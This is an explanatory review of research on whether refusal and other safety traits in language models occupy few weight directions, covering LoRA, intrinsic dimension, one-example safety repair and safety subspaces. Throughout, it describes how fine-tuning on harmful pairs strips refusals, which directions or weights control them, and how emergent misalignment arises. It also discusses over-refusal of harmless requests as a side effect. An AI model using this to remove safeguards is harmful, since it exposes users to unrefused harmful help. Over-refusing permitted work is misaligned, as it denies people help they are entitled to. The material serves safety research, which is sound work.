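# How to test whether safety traits are unusually low-dimensional in language models

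## What it means for a fine-tuning change to be low-dimensional

A language model's safety traits are dispositions that show across many kinds of prompt, such as refusing to help with a crime. Developers add these traits late in training, and further training can weaken or restore them. A trait shift is a change that training makes to a broad disposition like these. Some trait shifts need very little training data. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took chat models whose refusals had broken down after harmful training and restored the refusals with a single example. The example paired a question about bypassing security checks with a two-sentence refusal.

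The finding that one example can restore safety may mean that safety occupies an unusually small part of the model, a few directions among billions. A defender could then guard those directions, and an attacker could target them. But one example might also restore other lost traits, such as a habit of answering in rhyme, in which case the result would be about fine-tuning in general rather than safety in particular. Choosing between these readings requires a definition of "small", a word researchers use for several different quantities.

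### Weights, adapters and rank

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies these lists by weight matrices, which are grids of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining sets the weights using a large body of general text. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller dataset with a narrower purpose. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, so each new task produces a complete new set of weights, which for GPT-3 means 175 billion numbers. To reduce that number, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed another method in *LoRA*.

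Their low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix W alone and adds a trainable correction to it:

W′ = W + AB

Here A is tall and thin, B is short and wide, and the rank is the number of columns in A, which equals the number of rows in B. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 entries. At rank 1, A is a single column of 4,096 numbers and B is a single row of 4,096, so the adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers, one for every 2,048 entries in W. This limits the corrections the adapter can make, because every row of AB must be a multiple of B's single row.

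Low rank and low dimension are different properties, though they are often discussed together. Even a rank-1 adapter can have many trainable numbers, because a model has many weight matrices. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives about 2.5 million trainable numbers for rank 1 on Qwen2.5-7B, which has roughly 7 billion weights, and 81 million for rank 32. A full-rank change can also be one-dimensional. If we fixed a full-rank matrix M in advance and trained only a number z that multiplies it, the correction zM would have rank 4,096 and dimension one.

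To find the rank of a change that training has already made, researchers use singular value decomposition (SVD). They subtract the old matrix from the new one and write the difference as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each singular value σ gives the size of its piece, and the pieces are ordered from largest to smallest. If the first few values are large and the rest are close to zero, those first few pieces reproduce nearly the whole change. The vectors u and v give the directions of each piece, so they can be used to check whether two different changes point the same way. The same decomposition works on a gradient, the list of adjustments computed from one training example, and Zhang and colleagues used it to analyze their refusal example.

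### Counting dimensions with random projections

The standard definition of dimension in this literature comes from Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. They wanted to know how many adjustable numbers a problem needs, as opposed to how many the network happens to have. Write all D weights of the network as one long list θ, with θ₀ for their values at the start. Draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, freeze it, and set

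θ = θ₀ + Pz

Training changes only z, a list of d numbers that all start at zero. Each number moves all the weights together along its own random direction. The experimenter picks a small d, trains, records the score, and repeats with a longer z until the score reaches a stated level. The value of d at that point is the intrinsic dimension.

Li and colleagues use a toy problem to explain why searching in random directions can lead to a solution. In the problem, 1,000 weights are divided into ten groups of 100, and the weights in the first group must sum to 1, those in the second to 2, and so on. Because there are only ten conditions, the weights can move in 990 independent directions from any solution without changing the sums, so the solutions form a 990-dimensional flat surface. A random plane almost surely meets this surface if it has 10 dimensions, but almost surely misses it if it has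 only 9. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, the number of conditions training has to satisfy.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this picture by defining intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. When the solutions form a flat sheet, this dimension is D minus the dimension of the sheet. But any bounded set of solutions has the full dimension D, regardless of its complexity, because a smaller random plane always has some chance of missing it. Anyone who measures intrinsic dimension in practice therefore has to accept near-solutions and decide how near they must be.

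Li and colleagues set the threshold at 90% of the score of the best directly trained model, and the smallest d that reaches it is called d90. They had first tried to require a score statistically indistinguishable from full training, but the resulting dimension depended on tiny differences in accuracy, so it varied widely and was sometimes nearly as high as D. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the example of a model that reaches 85% accuracy when all its weights are trained, for which d90 is the smallest d that reaches 76.5%. This is a lenient test if the model scored 70% before any training.

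The intrinsic dimension also depends on where training begins. As d grows, training tends to switch abruptly from failure to success, and Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, link the value of d at which this happens to the shape of the loss (the error that training reduces) around the starting point. In their analysis, two problems can have the same curvature and the same distance from start to solution but need different values of d, because the path to the solution follows steep directions in one and flat directions in the other. The intrinsic dimension of a fine-tuning task therefore depends on the pretrained model as well as the task.

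### From digit recognition to language models

Later arguments about safety rely on early measurements by Li and colleagues. They began with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and a network of 199,210 weights. Its d90 was about 750, or 0.4% of the total. Across twenty versions of the network with different depths and widths, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33. The extra weights added redundancy but barely changed the difficulty of the problem.

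They also shuffled the labels on the 50,000 training images, so that the network could only memorize them. For a network that had needed about 750 dimensions with the true labels, d90 rose to 190,000, or 3.8 trainable numbers per memorized label. (Accuracy on new images stays at chance in this setting, so they measured the 90% against training accuracy instead.) A large network therefore doesn't guarantee a small intrinsic dimension. Their results on other problems support this. Balancing an inverted pendulum took 4 dimensions, playing Atari Pong about 6,000, and classifying the photographs in ImageNet more than 500,000.

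All of those networks started from random weights. Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models. In one of their tasks, MRPC, the task is to judge whether two sentences paraphrase each other, and there are about 3,700 training pairs. RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, reached 90% of its full fine-tuning performance on MRPC with roughly 200 trainable numbers. It needed 774 on QQP, a similar task with pairs of questions and about 363,000 training examples. These counts are upper limits, since the directions were random and better ones might need fewer numbers. An ordinary random projection matrix for d = 1,000 would have taken up 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured substitute that they could apply without storing it.

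Aghajanyan and colleagues' findings on pretraining bear more directly on safety than the figure of 200 does. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 dimensions for MRPC and 8,030 for QQP. They also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured d90 on six tasks every 10,000 training steps. The dimension fell steadily, although pretraining never used the data for those tasks. Tasks that are hard for such models had higher dimensions throughout than easy ones, such as telling positive reviews from negative. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret d as the length of the description one must add to the pretrained model to specify the task, so a better pretrained model needs less added.

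Hu and colleagues took the idea for LoRA from these two papers, and some researchers now measure intrinsic dimension by counting LoRA parameters instead of random coordinates. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, using Gemma-3 4B and a fixed set of grade-school math problems. They changed only the form of the solutions in the training data and found the smallest adapter that reached the same training accuracy with each form. The model needed 1.49 million trainable parameters when the solutions were short programs and more than 5 billion when they were bare answers with no reasoning. (The second figure exceeds the size of the model because a full-rank adapter has twice as many parameters as the square matrix it corrects.) So fine-tuning a modern pretrained model on the same problems can be a large change or a small one.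 The 1.49 million figure doesn't mean that the math task is thousands of times larger than MRPC, because the two were counted in different units.

### Size, distinctness and sample cost

Saying that safety is low-dimensional can mean three separate things: that a few trainable coordinates are enough to produce the change, that the change runs along directions other tasks do not use, or that a few training examples are enough. The one-example repair is evidence about how many examples are needed. Zhang and colleagues argue separately, from the decomposition of the gradient, that a few coordinates are enough.

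Whether two weight updates are distinct has to be measured separately from how many dimensions each one has. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) decomposes two updates by SVD, keeps the leading directions of each, and computes the overlap between the subspaces they span. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. It has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which is the larger of the two subspace dimensions divided by the dimension of the surrounding space. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the expected overlap is about 0.005 for two random 20-dimensional subspaces and 0.5 for two random 2,048-dimensional ones. An observed overlap of 0.5 would therefore be far above chance in the first case and at chance in the second.

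A toy model with 1,000 weights, built like the one with ten sums, shows that each claim can be true while the other two are false. Two separate fine-tuning runs start from the same weights, one for "refusal" and one for "arithmetic". The dimension in the table is the number of random directions needed for an exact solution, and the overlap compares the directions that the two tasks constrain.

| What holds | Refusal requires | Arithmetic requires | One refusal example supplies | Dimension of refusal | Overlap | Refusal examples needed |
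|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small size only | The first 100 weights sum to 1 | The first 100 weights sum to 5 | The required sum, with a random error of about 10 | 1 | 1 | About 10,000 |
| Distinctness only | A set value for each of the first 500 weights | A set value for each of the last 500 weights | The value for one weight | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Low sample cost only | A set value for each of the 1,000 weights | A different set value for each of the 1,000 weights | All 1,000 values | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

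Because the error is about 10 per example, estimating the sum to within about 0.1 requires averaging over 10,000 examples.

In real training runs, too, a change can be small, distinct or learnable from few examples without being all three. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on a set of math word problems by training just 13 numbers. But they used reinforcement learning on thousands of problems, with three passes through the data, so the change was small but took many examples to learn. Ponkshe and colleagues found no sign in five models that safety has directions of its own. If they are right, safety is not distinct, but changing it could still require adjusting only a few numbers. A change learned from few examples may also be large, because a single example for a language model may contain hundreds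 of words, and the model is trained to fit each of them.

Refusal in the last row of the table has dimension 1,000 in a random basis. But the one example supplies the complete target, so its gradient points straight from the start to the solution. If that gradient is the only trainable direction, the same change has dimension 1. This is an informed basis, meaning one chosen with the help of the model's weights or the task's gradients. In such a basis, a change that needs few examples can be mistaken for a low-dimensional one. This caution applies to the result of Zhang and colleagues, who report an intrinsic dimension below 20 for safety in directions they took from the safety gradient, whereas the 200 for MRPC came from random directions.

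### Three candidate explanations

Even a sound measurement of refusal would not show why the change is small, because three explanations all predict that it will be.

If safety traits are unusually low-dimensional, training refusal and similar traits should take fewer coordinates than training other behaviors that are equally hard to train. We would expect this pattern if a small part of the model governed safety traits.

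If fine-tuning changes are generally low-dimensional, almost any task that a large pretrained model can learn through fine-tuning needs few coordinates. Safety would then look unusual only because researchers measured it without measuring comparable tasks.

The size of a fine-tuning change may depend mainly on prior knowledge, meaning how much of the behavior the model had before training. If so, bringing out an existing behavior takes a small change and teaching a new one takes a large one, whether or not the behavior concerns safety. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* and *Bits That Count* supply the main measurements for this view.

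## The case that safety traits are unusually low-dimensional

People who think safety traits are unusually low-dimensional tend to picture safety training as adding a gate. Before that training, a model can already write a phishing email and can usually tell that a request for one is harmful. Safety training connects these two abilities, so that the model declines requests that look harmful and answers the rest as before. The abilities are complex, but the gate only has to link one signal to one response, so adding or repairing it should take far fewer dimensions than learning a skill such as mathematics.

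Models lose their refusals easily, which is consistent with safety traits being low-dimensional. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, its attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test requests that a model fails to refuse, rose from 1.5% to 95.5%. A hundred pairs can hardly have supplied the content for answers to 330 test requests on many different subjects. The model must already have been able to produce most of that content, and the training changed whether it refused.

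### Refusal as a direction in the activations

Much of the early support for a simple gate came from activations, the lists of numbers that a model's layers pass along as it processes text. In 2024, researchers studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction in the activations controlled refusal in each one. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. But refusal probably involves more than one direction. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked how activations shift when safety fine-tuning teaches Llama 3 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and found that several perpendicular directions control the behavior together.

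Emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behavior that appears after training on narrow bad data such as risky financial advice, can have a similar structure. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a direction that they could add to misalign an ordinary chat model or remove to realign a misaligned one. Removing a direction taken from one fine-tuned model also realigned models trained on different datasets with larger adapters, which suggests that different training sets cause misalignment through a shared mechanism. To prevent emergent misalignment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified a small set of internal features that control the misaligned behavior and discouraged fine-tuning from strengthening them. Across six training domains, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, and the models still learned their target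 tasks.

But we can't infer from a direction in the activations how many coordinates training has to adjust in the weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) proves that if a layer's safety gradient stays within a few activation directions, then safety is sensitive to only a limited set of weight changes in that layer. That set can still be large. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a weight change that affects only one output direction has 4,096 free numbers, one for each input. The gate view therefore needs evidence from the weights as well.

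### Safety training through a narrow adapter

The most direct evidence of this kind comes from an attempt to avoid the "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability that often follows when developers teach a reasoning model to refuse. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals, adjusting either all the weights or only a LoRA adapter. Both methods made the models about equally safe on a test of 310 harmful requests. Adjusting all the weights lowered the models' scores on math, science and coding tests, while training only the adapter mostly kept the scores close to their original level.

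When Xue and Mirzasoleiman varied the adapter's rank on the 14-billion-parameter model, rank 1 gave the best balance between safety and reasoning on competition math and close to the best on science questions. Restricting the rank-1 adapter to one type of matrix in 16 of the 48 layers caused little or no loss. That version has about 300,000 trainable parameters, or one for about every 47,000 weights in the model.

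Full fine-tuning on the same refusals produced a much more spread-out change. Its stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, was about 40 to 100 in most layers. Ordinary training evidently doesn't produce the small change, so the low-dimensional claim has to be about the smallest change that would be enough.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result with a simplified linear model. A single matrix holds a base capability, such as reasoning, and an adapter of rank r has to add safety to it. Let s be the stable rank of the matrix that safety requires, b the stable rank of the base capability, and C the error of a model that has learned nothing. Then

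safety error ≥ C × (1 − r/s)

and, if the adapter has enough rank to represent safety,

base error ≤ C × overshoot/b

plus a small term for noise. Overshoot is the number of ranks the adapter has beyond those that safety needs.

If safety needed ten equally strong directions, a rank-1 adapter would leave at least 90% of the error in place. The success of rank 1 therefore suggests that safety needs very few. Any spare ranks cancel the strongest directions of the base capability, because on the safety data those directions only add noise. Under the bound on the base error, three spare ranks would add at most 3% of C to that error if the capability were spread evenly over 100 directions, but up to 75% if it were spread over four. In simulations with s at 1.2, no adapter rank worked for both tasks when b was also 1.2. A narrow range of ranks worked when b was 15.5, and a wide range worked when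 b was 118.5.

The theory predicts that an adapter will protect a complex capability better than a simple one. To test this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which follows instructions but has no special training in reasoning. The adapter no longer balanced safety and usefulness well, which is the result they expected if instruction following has fewer dimensions than reasoning.

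This is weak confirmation, because they call the difference in dimension plausible but did not measure it, and the model was also much smaller than the other three. The failure also doesn't follow easily from their formula. Safety requires at least one rank, so a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix cannot exceed the rank it requires. If the failed adapter had rank 1, as in their main experiments, the damage came from something the linear model leaves out, perhaps the combined effect of adapters in many layers.

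Another way to find the smallest sufficient change is to start with completed safety training and test how much of it can be discarded. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-2-7B on 65,600 examples of human preferences, decomposed the resulting weight change by SVD, and added back only the leading directions. Six directions per weight matrix brought the ASR to within one percentage point of the fully trained model's.

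Perin and colleagues call the span of these leading directions the safety subspace, and they found that strengthening the change along it makes safety more durable. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, the strengthened model had an ASR of 7%, compared with 52% without the strengthening. After fine-tuning on explicitly harmful examples, the ASRs were 9% and 63%. The strengthened model could still learn from fine-tuning on grade-school math, reaching 36.5% accuracy, compared with 37.1% without the strengthening.

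These results show that a few directions account for much of the refusal behavior, but not that those directions affect only safety. The same preference training may also have changed tone, format and helpfulness, which ASR doesn't measure. For instance, Ponkshe and colleagues found that directions that amplify safe behavior also amplify useful behavior.

Rank-1 adapters can also move a model the other way. Soligo and colleagues describe using them to induce emergent misalignment. Each adapter amounts to one direction multiplied by one number, so they could study the adapters individually. Some specialized in the topic of the training data, while others produced general misalignment. This split suggests a test of the gate view. A model trained on bad financial advice can fit the data either by giving bad advice about finance or by behaving badly everywhere. Both solutions fit the same data,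 so if the broad one takes a smaller change than the narrow one, differences between datasets cannot be the reason.

### Repair with a single example

Zhang and colleagues started with 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, each paired with a refusal written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used an algorithm to find the one example that would bring the damaged model's answers to harmful requests closest to the original model's, while leaving its other answers unchanged. The result was the question about bypassing security checks. To repair the model, they trained it on that example alone for 10 epochs, or passes.

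| Model | Original ASR | ASR after 100 harmful examples | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair worked about as well on models trained on 1,000 harmful examples as on those trained on 100. It also converged within ten passes on Llama-2 models ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The repair preserved skills from other training. A Llama model that had learned to write database queries alongside the harmful material scored 97.3 on queries before the repair and 97.1 after.

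The choice of example made some difference. On a damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat with an attack success rate of 95.2%, a general refusal example lowered the rate to 0.3% or less. Among topic-specific examples, a refusal about illegal activity lowered it to 0.6%, and one about malware lowered it to 16.4%. Even the malware example restored most refusals on other subjects, as expected if a single mechanism controls them all.

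Zhang and colleagues explain the repair by the gradient's concentration in a few directions. They decomposed the gradient of a safety example and measured how much of its energy (the sum of the squared singular values) lies in the largest components. The top 20 held 86% in Llama-2, 92% in Llama-3.1, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen. They also compared the gradients of three general refusals with the average gradient of the whole safety set. The subspace overlap ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, so a single refusal changes the weights in much the same directions as the full set.

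Zhang and colleagues write that safety gradients have the highest concentration of energy, but their table contains only safety gradients. The gradient of a short example is always somewhat concentrated, since each token can add at most one to its rank. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the number of training steps depends on the effective rank of the loss's curvature rather than on the number of parameters. But they assume that this effective rank is low, and the proof applies to any loss that meets this assumption, including losses unrelated to safety.

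Their figure of fewer than 20 dimensions comes from a separate experiment, in which they kept only the k largest components of the safety gradient and applied them directly to the damaged model as a correction. They report in the main text that 20 components restore the earlier level of safety, but in the appendix the refusal rate nearly matches its original level at k = 50.

Here k is the rank of a correction taken from the gradient, which has already fixed the direction and relative size of every component. Neither number is therefore an intrinsic dimension in the sense of Li and colleagues.

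### Restored judgment or more refusal

In all three models in the table, the repair lowered the ASR below its original level. Mistral, for example, failed to refuse 23.6% of harmful requests before the damage and 16.4% after the repair. If the repair had simply undone the damage, the rate would have returned to about 23.6%. The model may have become better at recognizing harm or more willing to refuse in general.

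Refusing everything that sounds risky is a simpler behavior than refusing only what is actually harmful, and refusing everything is simpler still. A repair that produced either of these simpler behaviors would look low-dimensional, but that would be weak evidence that safety itself is low-dimensional.

One of the alternative repair examples illustrates this worry. The user writes "Tell me something bad", and the model answers that it doesn't understand the question. The answer doesn't mention harm, yet training on this example alone reduced the attack success rate of damaged Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 models to zero. The training may have reactivated the original gate, or it may have taught the models to be unhelpful whenever a request sounds bad.

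Zhang and colleagues tested the repaired models on database queries, math problems, dialogue summaries, general knowledge and conversation, and performance held up. They did not use a benchmark for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and such tests contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. When they varied the strength of the gradient correction, a strength between 1.0 and 1.2 restored safety and preserved usefulness, but above 1.2 the model began to refuse ordinary requests.

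Xue and Mirzasoleiman similarly mention that their fully fine-tuned models often refused to answer coding problems, so part of the safety tax may be over-refusal, which the rank-1 adapter kept from spreading. Every response in their training data contained the same brief thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. Such short, uniform responses may be easy to learn whatever their content.

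### Why a small safety subspace would be fragile

Training on unrelated data, such as math problems, often weakens refusals, which is puzzling if safety depends on only a few directions in weight space. A random update to n weights puts on average only d/n of its squared length into any given d directions. For 20 directions among 7 billion weights, that is about three parts in a billion, so training on math problems should almost always leave those directions nearly unchanged.

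Springer and colleagues try to resolve this puzzle with a theory of curvature. They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how strongly the model's outputs respond to small changes in the weights. For a small weight change Δθ,

loss of safety ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

They assume that F has a few large eigenvalues, so that movement in a few directions causes nearly all the damage. Training on another task may start out perpendicular to these directions, but its path can curve toward them. The distance moved along them then grows with the square of training time t, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. Early damage therefore grows at least as fast as t⁴. If it grows exactly as t⁴, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

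To test the assumption about F, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe answers and found that the eigenvalues fall off steeply. The low-dimensional view predicts this, but 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the steep fall was partly a result of the sample size. Springer and colleagues also say that a few directions typically dominate the curvature of neural networks, so a Fisher matrix computed from answers to math problems might show a similar fall.

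The theory of Springer and colleagues should also predict which datasets are dangerous. They scored how far each fine-tuning update moved along the sensitive directions and compared these scores with the harmfulness of the resulting models on a scale from 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the harmful datasets from the benign ones. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness, although LoRA could do just as much damage. Training LLaMA-3.2-3B on risky financial advice raised its harmfulness from 1.11 to 4.71 with LoRA, and to 3.82 with full fine-tuning. They suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions which the original Fisher matrix doesn't capture. If so, a safety subspace measured before fine-tuning may be a poor predictor of an adapter's effects.

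They also cite earlier work in which changing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. This is evidence that the weights responsible for safety are distinct, but it is weaker evidence that safety is low-dimensional, since 3% of 7 billion weights is still 210 million.

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) attribute the fragility to the order of training. They propose that long early phases of training establish dominant behaviors, that later safety training moves the model only a short way from them, and that further fine-tuning tends to pull it back. They derived a "reversion direction" in the activations from the training history and measured its cosine similarity to the model's drift, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.43 after the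 first update and 0.65 by step 20. Blocking movement along this direction reduced harmful behavior from 19.0% to 8.5% while only slightly reducing performance on the new task.

All 24 of Poppi and Lukas's measurements exceeded the 99th percentile of a baseline of random directions in activation space. This rules out chance, but many directions with some connection to training might also pass this test. The blocking experiment is stronger evidence that the direction matters. Poppi and Lukas don't claim that it is the only safety direction, and their hypothesis isn't specific to safety, since they apply it equally to capabilities that return after a developer has trained a model to forget them. If they are right, safety is fragile because developers add it late, and any other trait added at the same stage should be about as easy to lose.

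### The missing comparison

All of this evidence fits the view that safety is low-dimensional. To show that safety is unusually low-dimensional, researchers need to apply the same procedure to a non-safety task. A rank-1 adapter can teach a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse, but another might teach it to answer in rhyme just as well, with as little harm to its reasoning. Researchers also need to compare the six directions that restore refusals in Llama-2 with the number needed to restore a non-safety behavior learned in a different update.

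Much of the material for the one-example repair already exists. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to write database queries, which raised Llama's score on that task from 26.4 to 98.3. They could compute the gradient of a single query example, report its energy alongside the safety figures, and test whether ten passes over that example restore the skill to a model that has lost it.

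## The case that all fine-tuning looks this way

Researchers who doubt that safety is special don't dispute that a small adapter can restore refusals, but they ask whether an adapter of the same size could also change arithmetic, output format or tone. If training a handful of numbers can shift any of these, we should expect it to shift safety too, so restoring refusals this way isn't evidence that safety is special.

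This view builds on experiments by Aghajanyan and colleagues, in which pretraining steadily lowered the dimension of six tasks whose data it never used. If pretraining prepares a model for so many tasks at once, it should lower the dimension of refusal too. Later work supports this view, finding that other behaviors can be changed by adjusting very few numbers and failing to find weight directions specific to safety.

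### Thirteen trainable numbers

Even a rank-1 LoRA has millions of trainable numbers, and Morris and colleagues designed TinyLoRA to go below that floor. It starts from an earlier method, LoRA-XS, which decomposes each frozen matrix W by SVD and keeps the r largest pieces. The directions of these pieces form the matrices U and V, and their singular values form Σ. Training changes only a small r × r matrix R between them:

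W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

At r = 2, R has four entries, however large W is. TinyLoRA then builds R from u fixed random matrices and trains only the amount of each:

R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ

With u = 1, each weight matrix has a single trainable number, which scales one random pattern. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, so this gives 196 trainable numbers. Matrices can also share numbers. If about 15 matrices share each number, the total falls to 13, and if all of them share the same number, it falls to one.

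U and V are the directions in which W already acts most strongly, so this basis depends on the model's weights but not on the arithmetic task. TinyLoRA's small parameter counts are therefore harder to attribute to the choice of basis than the 20 components of the one-example repair, which came from the safety gradient itself.

Morris and colleagues trained these numbers by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above their group's average more likely. Their result with 13 numbers, a rise from 76% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. With 120 numbers the model reached 95%, and a single number added about 4 points. (Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers, so the count depends on the training method as well as the task.)

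They also trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested the models on six math benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the number of trainable parameters in brackets.

| Model | Before training | Small TinyLoRA | Larger TinyLoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 45.0 (252) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 53.2 (196) | 55.2 |
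| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 43.7 (196) | 52.8 (392) | 59.5 |

In the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, training 13 parameters recovered 66% of the gap in scores between no training and full fine-tuning, and training 196 recovered 87%. In the Math model of the same size, training 196 parameters recovered only 29%. These percentages are approximate because Morris and colleagues took the scores for untrained and fully fine-tuned models from another group's work.

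The 15-point gain on GSM8K is less certain than it looks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 76% in that experiment but at 88.2% in the one with harder problems, where training 13 parameters raises it only to 91.8%. Results in *How Low Can You Go* suggest why starting scores can vary so much. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B solves 64.9% of GSM8K problems when it samples each word according to its probability, but 88.0% when it always picks the likeliest word. Training 16 parameters raised the first score by 14.8 points and the second by only 0.7, so most of the gain in the sampled score came from the model more reliably giving answers it already rated likeliest.

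That doesn't defeat the argument about safety, since restoring lost refusals may be the same sort of change. The result also doesn't hold in every model, which is a more serious problem. With up to four trainable numbers, reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-7B by 6.9 points on a harder math test, but it improved Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points. These three models solved only 1–3% of the training problems at the start, so nearly all their groups of answers earned identical rewards and produced no gradient. But a search method that doesn't need gradients did little better, which suggests that adjusting these few numbers could improve the models only slightly.

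So the claim that a handful of numbers is enough for any task is false. Prasad and colleagues provide another counterexample, in which learning bare answers to math problems took 5 billion parameters. A milder version of the general view could still be true, which is that safety takes about as many coordinates as other behaviors that fine-tuning changes easily.

### Other skills and a robot's carrying style

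Math is a narrow basis even for the milder claim, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to other fields. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) applied TinyLoRA to math, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In each domain, they used reinforcement learning to train a rank-64 LoRA on Qwen3.5-4B, then trained a TinyLoRA version of the same model to imitate the LoRA-trained model word by word. They also rounded each trained number to one of five values.

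The TinyLoRA models kept 84–97% of the larger adapters' accuracy. They kept a smaller share of the gain from training, because the models already had some of that accuracy beforehand. But Zhu and colleagues also calculated a lower limit, with 95% confidence, on each model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind, and these limits were 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's accuracy. Database queries are a useful case because they were the example of an ordinary skill in the one-example repair experiments.

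These are all skills, whereas refusal is a disposition. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (Tcheng and Zhu, 2026) provides a closer match. It uses TinyLoRA to make a simulated robot carry objects higher. The robot's controller is a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Carrying height is a style that can show across many tasks, much as refusal shows across many prompts.

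An adapter with 256 trainable parameters, found by evolutionary search, made the robot carry objects 120 and 135 mm higher on the two tasks used for training and 74 mm higher on a task it had not trained on. Adding the word "high" to the instruction had almost no effect. The adapter also reduced the robot's success rate on the eight untrained tasks from 96% to 24%. Reinforcement learning with the same number of parameters raised the height less and left the success rate at 54%. When Tcheng and Zhu scaled the reinforcement learning update down to 60% of its strength, the robot kept half of the added height and its success rate recovered to 93%.

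They also compared adapters of different sizes, scaling each so that the robot still succeeded on 90% of untrained tasks. Carrying height shifted by 0.13 times its normal spread when reinforcement learning trained 8 numbers, and by 1.65 times when it trained 256. A few numbers could change the style, but more were needed to change it without damaging other behavior. Similarly, a safety repair to refusal that must preserve math and database skills faces a stricter test than a control task judged only on whether the target behavior changed.

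### A search for directions that only safety uses

A safety change could be ordinary in size and still use its own directions. Some training methods depend on this. The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) estimates which weight directions matter for abilities such as reasoning and coding, then keeps safety training away from them. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly restricts safety updates to directions that don't change how the model processes general reasoning data.

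Ponkshe and colleagues looked for separate safety directions in five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. For each, they computed an alignment update by subtracting the base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which the developer had trained to be helpful and harmless. They decomposed this update by SVD and put its k leading output directions in a matrix Uₖ. Projecting any other update with P = UₖUₖᵀ keeps only the part that lies along those directions.

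Next they fine-tuned each aligned model on either 20,000 math examples or 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. For each resulting update Δ, they computed the energy-kept ratio:

energy kept = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The ratio is 1 if the update lies entirely along the chosen directions and 0 if it is perpendicular to them. If the leading directions were specific to safety, the harmful update should have a higher ratio than the math update.

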